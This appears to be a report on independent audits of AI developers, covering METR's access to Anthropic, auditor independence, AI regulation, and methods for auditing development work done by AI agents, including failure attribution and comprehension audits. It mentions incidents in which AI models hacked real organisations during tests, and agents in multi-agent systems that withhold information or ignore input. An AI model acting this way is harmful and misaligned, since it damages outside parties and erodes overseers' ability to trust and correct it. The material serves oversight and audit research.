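METR's investigation of the four Anthropic hacking incidents has already been useful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the fourth incident only while assembling transcripts for METR. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included no findings from the investigation, though the list leaves out some of METR's reports.

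### More access, and more redaction

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The veto right still matters, because readers would never learn of a review that the company had vetoed.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a METR team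 had begun work, and the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

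METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and rested on much deeper access than the October review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions, and describe some of what was missing. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. In the companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that choice affects the conclusion about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

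In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had warned against relying on this kind of private judgment. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly.

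In response to this sort of demand, Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full text. That would let someone outside the audit team check its reasoning, but regulators would be the only readers of the full text from outside the company.

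Giving an auditor deep access can also add risk, because attackers may then target the auditor to get the AI company's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

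### Independence, delay and easy targets

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

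METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is some evidence of independence. But it has agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk in all four of the 2026 reviews. The risk may have been low each time, or friendly reviewers may have been lenient, and four agreements are too few to tell which. A better test would be for a second team with no ties to Anthropic to examine the same evidence without knowing METR's conclusions.

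Research from another industry shows that auditors' reports can be less accurate when they depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

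There is also good evidence that inspections can prevent harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it had not inspected.

Both results may be hard to repeat in AI. California's inspectors could impose fines, which METR cannot, and injuries are common enough to count. In Gujarat, a second person could repeat a chimney measurement. AI auditors have no equally simple measure of whether a company is heading for a rare disaster. They could still borrow the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways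 to pay auditors.

Audits also tend to arrive late. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. That is about long enough for a new major model to come out, according to the estimate Gomez and colleagues cite. The March review took only about a month, but it relied partly on the model's record since launch, which an auditor advising on the launch could not have used. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Having METR staff inside the company could shorten the delay for METR's other reviews, if those staff see problems in time to act.

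The last objection is that auditors examine what is easy to see. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen unintentionally. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with the topics and arguments that the company had chosen, while the open network was at a vendor. Employee-like access lets auditors look elsewhere, but six people still have to decide where. To limit the bias, they could examine the models, vendors and handoffs that seem most dangerous, along with some chosen at random from a full list.

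### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require an outside audit of the whole company. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the code must decide who will assess whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They may give this job to an internal audit department or an outside firm.

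The United States has no federal law that requires audits of AI developers, and the White House accord is only a pledge. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to hire an assessor. According to Brundage and colleagues, the laws in California and New York fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social effects such as emotional dependence. The European code fully covers the first three and partly covers social effects.

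Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to tests that go wrong. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the exemption puts the companies' hacking tests beyond the law's reach. The companies' intention to run simulations supports that view, but the fact that the models attacked real organisations counts against it. The answer may depend on whether an accidental internet connection turns a simulation into a real-world test. A developer testing a model it had already released would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

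## Auditing development work done by AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Auditors of a whole company depend on staff who can explain what they built. AI agents now do much of the building, so there may be nobody who can explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own figures for how much of their code AI writes. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. Greg Brockman put OpenAI's share at 80%, and Anthropic said that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The Decoder reported Anthropic's share as over 90%.

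Development work includes more than code. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

A person can approve work without understanding it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. One employee there described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

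### More code to review

If agents let a company build thirty components instead of ten, the number of possible handoffs grows almost tenfold, from 45 pairs to 435. Most pairs never exchange anything, but someone has to know which ones do. Agents also work alone for long stretches. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. In that time, an agent could change both sides of an interface before anyone looked at either.

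Suppose two agents had written the classifier and the sampler in the harm-score example. Asking the training team what it thought the score meant might not help, because it's possible that nobody on the team had thought about it. But the agent that wrote the sampler might have stated its assumption in its transcript, whereas human programmers often leave their assumptions unwritten. An auditor could find the assumption there only if they knew to look for it.

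Bodkin and colleagues searched for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

Reviewers may be spreading the same effort over more code. If output rises by 183% and the number of comments stays the same, comments per line fall to 1/2.83, or about 35%, of their earlier level. The match is rough because the two figures cover different groups of contributors, and comment counts do not measure how much anyone understood. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which using AI to learn a programming library impaired developers' understanding of it.

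### How teams of agents fail

Developers often make several agents work together, for example with one planning, others writing code and another checking the result. Each handoff between them is an interface. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 transcripts from seven popular multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups.

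| Group | Rough share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | A little over 40% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions or repeats finished steps |
| Misalignment between agents | About a third | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Checking the result | A little over a fifth | The team stops too early, or checks its work badly or not at all |

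Human experts applied these categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two people would agree on half of the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%.

The taxonomy is better for sorting failures than for predicting them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a developer cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 types of failure it is most likely to show. A newer taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for one failure because several causes can interact. However, it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and the same lapses might be common in discussions that ended well. Perrow criticised accident investigators for similarly examining only cases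 that went wrong.

### Which agent, and at which step?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could find where a team of agents had gone wrong, using 184 failures in a collection called Who&When. Three experts marked the decisive error in each transcript, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

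Language models looked for the error in each transcript by reading it whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

By October 2026, the best accuracy in identifying the exact step had more than tripled. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, picks out suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one failure, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked one of the films while comparing two rankings, and at step 19 the team reported five films in common instead of six. The map connected the wrong count to step 16.

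*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map and lets an agent explore it. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on a language model's internal signals as the model reads the transcript.

| Method | Part of Who&When | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
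| Deng and colleagues | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Teams designed by software | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Team designed by people | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Teams designed by software | Not reported | 45.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Team designed by people | Not reported | 33.3% |

Across both parts combined, Bakish and colleagues found about 47% of the steps, so Deng and colleagues have the best overall result. Changing only the layout can also raise accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the software-designed teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already work out the structure.

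An auditor can use these methods to decide where to start reading. Deng and colleagues came within three steps of the marked error about 72% of the time. But the methods assume that each failure has one earliest mistake, which does not suit interaction failures. In the harm-score example, changing either the column heading or the sampler would have prevented the damage, and neither was a mistake under its own team's specification. A method that must name the earliest step would tend to point to the data team, and the developer might overlook the missing agreement between the two teams.

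### Why planted errors are easier to find

Because labelling real failures is slow, researchers also plant errors in agents' runs. Scores are much higher on planted errors than on real failures. On samples from Who&When Pro, a collection of runs with planted errors, Deng and colleagues found 80.3% of the steps containing the errors. Jin and colleagues found 91.4% after training on other examples from the same collection.

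*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that superficial cues can produce high scores at locating planted errors. In the transcripts of one text-game agent, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 cases, so always picking the last step with reasoning was 99.7% accurate without using the content of that reasoning. Models trained on these transcripts scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning after the error.

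Another collection, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. A simple classifier given the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which also had access to the earlier steps, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

When auditors plant cases to measure how well a transcript search works, the measured detection rate will be too high if the planted transcripts differ from real ones in some trivial way. Auditors can check for this by running a simple classifier that reads each step separately. If it finds the planted cases about as well as the full search does, the auditors should write less obvious cases.

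### Questioning people without AI help

Tracing methods explain a failure that someone has already noticed. The comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, can be used even when nothing seems wrong. It tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

The auditors, who preferably come from outside the company, follow its projects and choose contributions to examine. A contribution might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to training, however many agents worked on it. The auditors pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden increase in code with few review comments. If people don't adequately understand a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one that is poorly understood (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If the share is 5%, the auditors need 90 random audits for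 the same chance.

Auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. For contributions they did not pick at random, they may decide that a meeting is unnecessary and explain why in a report. Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails, and they follow up on the answers. Anyone who learned something about the work after finishing it has to say so, because the auditors are assessing what people understood when they did it.

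Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They do not expect anyone to explain a trained model's behaviour better than the rest of the industry can. The team passes, passes conditionally with a deadline for closing a less important gap, or fails if there is even one critical gap.

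After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The result should not affect anyone's performance review, so that people have less reason to bluff.

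### An invented case

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audit with a fictional case in which agents had written about 70% of a harness for running experiments. They state in an appendix that Claude Fable generated the case, that they edited it, and that it does not describe any actual organisation, team or audit.

In the story, a team of five builds a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them, and sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. The automated tests pass, and people review every change promptly. The auditors choose the project because the team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen.

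The team explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a team member finds that the code instead replaces each missing score with the median of the completed runs. Nobody knows whether an unfinished version has ever reached the queue, and the team fails.

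Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program averages scores for accuracy, regression tests and safety. The best completed run gets 0.82, 0.90 and 0.96, an average of 0.89. Another run gets 0.88 and 0.92 but stops before the safety test, so the program gives it the median safety score of 0.94. This raises its average to 0.91, and it goes to the other teams with a safety score for a test it didn't take.

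This is a component failure because testing the program on one unfinished run would have exposed the fault, although the fault would mainly harm teams that trusted the queue. The case explains the procedure but provides no evidence that it works, because it is fictional and its auditor happens to ask the right question.

In a second invented case, an engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test under different conditions, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer understands what happened, even without a justification for excluding the first result, so a pass does not mean that the work is sound.

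### What AI auditors find and miss

An AI auditor might have found the fault in the harness just by reading the code. Companies already use AI this way. OpenAI's automated search of past training runs found reward code that could read the models' reasoning, and Anthropic used AI to scan transcripts in two stages.

Researchers have measured how many failures AI readers miss. Cemri and colleagues had a model label failures using their taxonomy, and it found 77% of those that human experts had marked. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked every step in 1,828 transcripts of agent teams. Two people then audited 45 of the transcripts and found 21 failures that it had missed, in 11 of them.

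Only five of those 21 were on both people's lists, so the people missed some too. If each found 13, the model missed an estimated 34 in all (13 × 13 / 5), including about 13 that neither person found. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it shows why one human check cannot establish an AI auditor's miss rate.

Human judgment is also inconsistent in some cases. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and an AI judge labelled problems in the same transcripts of agent teams. On four types of label, the AI judge's agreement with the experts' majority ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.73. For one type, which required finding every made-up value in long deductions, the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.40, while the AI judge's agreement with their majority was 0.71.

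These studies used transcripts of agents working on set tasks. They did not measure how well AI finds faults in a developer's own training code or in handoffs between the developer's teams.

### Too slow, or blind in the same places

Human audits may be too slow to find most individual faults. Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to complete about two audits a week. If a company finishes 200 contributions a week, the auditors would examine 1% of them. That could be enough to detect a general loss of understanding, which is the audits' main purpose. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that qualified outside auditors are scarce and that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits.

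Another reason comprehension audits can miss interaction failures is that each one examines a single contribution and the people responsible for it. In the harm-score example, each team could explain its own work, so both might pass. To catch a misreading like that one, auditors would have to audit some of the handoffs themselves and question both teams.

AI auditors can read far more than human auditors, but they may overlook the same faults as the agents that did the work. Suppose agents leave 100 faults and an AI auditor misses 20 of them. A second auditor with the same miss rate would leave four if its errors were independent, but all 20 if it missed the same ones. If a model misread an ambiguous column heading, a copy of that model could easily misread it too. Using a different company's model might help, though models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

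Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That demand is reasonable, but comprehension audits have not met it either, since nobody has reported a trial at a leading developer. The two methods also test different things. An AI auditor could correctly report that a program has no faults even if nobody at the company understands the program, and then nobody there could tell when the auditor was wrong.

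### A trial to compare them

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 comprehension audits over three months. They estimate that it would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff 150 hours, not counting onboarding and setting up access. The auditors would first grade each team separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found few gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audit was poor at revealing gaps. The pilot also has no AI auditor for comparison.

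A better comparison would apply both methods to the same work. For example, a company could randomly choose 20 recent contributions and 20 handoffs between teams. Human auditors would question the people responsible. Two AI auditors, one built on the same model as the company's agents and the other on a different company's model, would each read the code, logs and transcripts. No auditor would see another's findings. Engineers would decide which faults were real without knowing who had reported them, and the company would add any faults found over the next six months.

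The main result would be the share of all known faults that each method found, with a separate count for handoffs. The company would also record false alarms, hours spent, and any gaps in people's understanding that did not correspond to a fault. Comparing the two AI auditors would help show whether a different model reduces shared blind spots.

Planted faults could help measure the AI auditors in this trial, provided that simple cues did not reveal them, but it would be unfair to test people's understanding of code that someone had secretly changed. At two a week, the 40 human audits would take 20 weeks. If the company had newer models by then, it could run them on the same records to see whether they found faults that the earlier models had missed.
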